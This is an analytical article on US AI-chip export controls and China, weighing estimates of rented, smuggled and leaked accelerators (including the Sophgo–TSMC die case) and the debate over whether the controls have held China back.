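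Chinese companies get more computing power by renting from foreign data centers than from any other source in ChinaTalk's count, though this is also ChinaTalk's least certain estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents from American providers alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent, a Chinese internet company, access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese provider. Those chips have the computing power of about 37,500 H100s, roughly fifty times the threshold above which the November 2026 rule requires a license to supply a data center serving Chinese companies. Such deals were legal when the Carnegie Endowment published its account in May, and many of the contracts run for five to seven years.

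Rented, smuggled or lawfully imported accelerators make up about two-thirds of ChinaTalk's total, and even a perfect foundry rule would not have affected them. But rented accelerators are easier to take away than those in China. If the US government cut off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centers, they would lose the rented accelerators, the largest item in the table, while Huawei would keep its Ascend chips.

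### How good is the evidence?

The physical evidence is the best, but it can't provide a total. TechInsights found TSMC's dies in a 910B and in several samples of the 910C. Suppose that half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies instead. The chance that five randomly chosen samples would all contain TSMC's would be

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

so a handful of teardowns could say a lot about the whole product line. But a laboratory takes the samples it can get. If they all came from one batch, they would reveal little about the rest.

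Court records are strong evidence about particular shipments. One case in Epoch AI's list rests on a plea deal, but it involved only 1,776 H100s. The largest case, against employees of the American server maker Supermicro, involves $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to a front company. Prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million of them reached China, but have yet to prove it. No court has tested the number of dies in the Sophgo case.

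The officials who spoke to CSIS may have had access to excellent records, but nobody can check what they said, and officials who want stricter controls have a reason to share alarming numbers. The 2.9 million figure comes from a named source, SemiAnalysis, but it relies partly on the firm's own model of the supply chain. News articles have repeated the figure so often that it looks better established than it is. Notebookcheck, for example, mentions dies for "nearly three million" Ascend chips, which makes the leak sound larger because a 910C needs two dies.

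News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. Estimates of Huawei's own output have varied even more. An earlier article by Epoch AI used a reported figure of 200,000 910Bs for 2024, while SemiAnalysis's figure for all Ascends that year is two and a half times as high.

### Counting what nobody has found

Known cases are only part of the total, because a successful smuggler doesn't appear in an indictment. Epoch AI corrects for this in roughly the following way:

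$$\text{true total} = \frac{\text{alleged total} \times \text{share of allegations that are right}}{\text{share of smuggling that comes to light}}$$

The allegations in its list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If 80 percent of that is right, the true total depends almost entirely on how much smuggling comes to light:

| Share that comes to light | True total |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 280,000 |
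| 25% | About 900,000 |
| 10% | About 2.3 million |

Epoch AI considers this whole range possible and takes about 25 percent as its median, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its result from this method is 530,000, lower than the table suggests, because it also discounts the largest cases. For instance, it allows for the possibility that none of the chips missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, reached China.

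A second method starts from the buyers' side in China, where journalists have found dozens of dealers selling banned chips. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the amount each one sells, which gives a median estimate of 700,000. The rough agreement between the two methods is reassuring, although they share some sources.

Trade statistics provide another check that doesn't depend on smugglers being caught. China recorded importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. If those servers were like the ones in the Supermicro case, they would contain about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of them may already be in the list of alleged cases, so the two figures can't simply be added.

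The same correction doesn't work for foundries, because Sophgo is the only well-documented case and one case is too few to estimate how many others there were. Any undiscovered orders were probably smaller than Sophgo's, since an order for millions of dies is hard to overlook. They may also have been for chips that outsiders can't easily buy and open, such as the networking switches that SemiAnalysis suspects Huawei of getting from TSMC. The known total therefore probably includes most of the accelerator dies that leaked before October 2024, but it may leave out many orders for other chips.

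Detection also takes time. Sophgo placed orders in 2023, and the public first heard about them in October 2024. If no similar case from 2026 has come to light, that may be because the foundry rule works or because nobody has yet taken apart a chip that would reveal one.

### Have the controls failed?

The Sophgo case can be cited as evidence that the controls have failed or that they have held China back. Huawei got millions of dies despite the ban, but only through Sophgo's order, which ended once TSMC found out.

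*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) makes an early case against the controls. It argues that better software lets Chinese developers do more with permitted chips, so limits on hardware lose their effect even if nobody breaks the rules. Its main example is Tencent, which powered a large AI model with the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. If the paper is right, the number of dies that leaked hardly matters.

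More recent evidence on this side comes from China's own chip industry. Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026, TrendForce forecast in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* that domestic accelerators would take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market that year. Deng (2026) also describes Nvidia's retreat in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the fall that the Ascend was outselling Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Hugging Face notes in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips now run popular AI models and are beginning to train them.

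Market share is a poor measure of success, though. Nvidia's share fell largely because the US and Chinese governments both restricted its sales. Huawei seems to have most of a market in which customers still can't get enough chips. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei moved up the launch of its next training chip by three quarters but admitted that supply can't keep up with demand.

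The evidence on training is also unclear. DeepSeek said it had optimized its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that the model was partly trained on them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers several stages, and that Huawei didn't say which one used its chips. Fine-tuning a model takes much less computing power than the first stage, in which it learns from trillions of words. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train another model on Ascend chips, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and gone back to Nvidia.

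Those who think the controls work point to quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's output to fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by another think tank, the Institute for Progress, that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States in 2026. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been shrinking, according to Epoch AI. (That leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median for smuggling would bring the share to about 8 percent.)

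SemiAnalysis argues that the controls have been effective and that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory. But without any controls, many of Huawei's customers would probably have bought from Nvidia instead, and Huawei might have sold fewer accelerators than it does now, even though China as a whole would have had far more computing power. The controls can therefore hold back Chinese AI companies while helping Huawei.

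| Question | If the controls have failed | If they have held China back | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does Huawei's output compare with Nvidia's? | It catches up | It stays far behind | Less than 4% in 2026, and probably falling |
| What happens when the foreign parts run out? | Huawei keeps growing | Huawei's output drops | It grew in 2026, but partly on stockpiled parts |
| Which chips do Chinese AI companies use? | Mostly Chinese ones | Nvidia's whenever they can get them | Both, with heavy renting of Nvidia's abroad |
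| Are accelerators still scarce in China? | No | Yes | Yes |

The evidence on quantity favors the view that the controls have held China back. Companies that had enough accelerators at home wouldn't need to smuggle hundreds of thousands of them or rent a million more. CSIS concluded in March 2025 that controls can "slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts but not stop them, and that conclusion has held up well. *Whack-a-Chip*'s argument is harder to settle, because it depends on how much computing power a good model needs. Better software also helps American companies, which have far more hardware to run it on.

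The effect of the leak should be easier to see in 2027, when Huawei will have used up most of its foreign dies and memory. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei could exceed that by using slower memory again, as it did with the 950PR, or by smuggling. If it ships far more accelerators than Chinese suppliers could have provided parts for, someone should take a few apart to check where the dies and memory came from.
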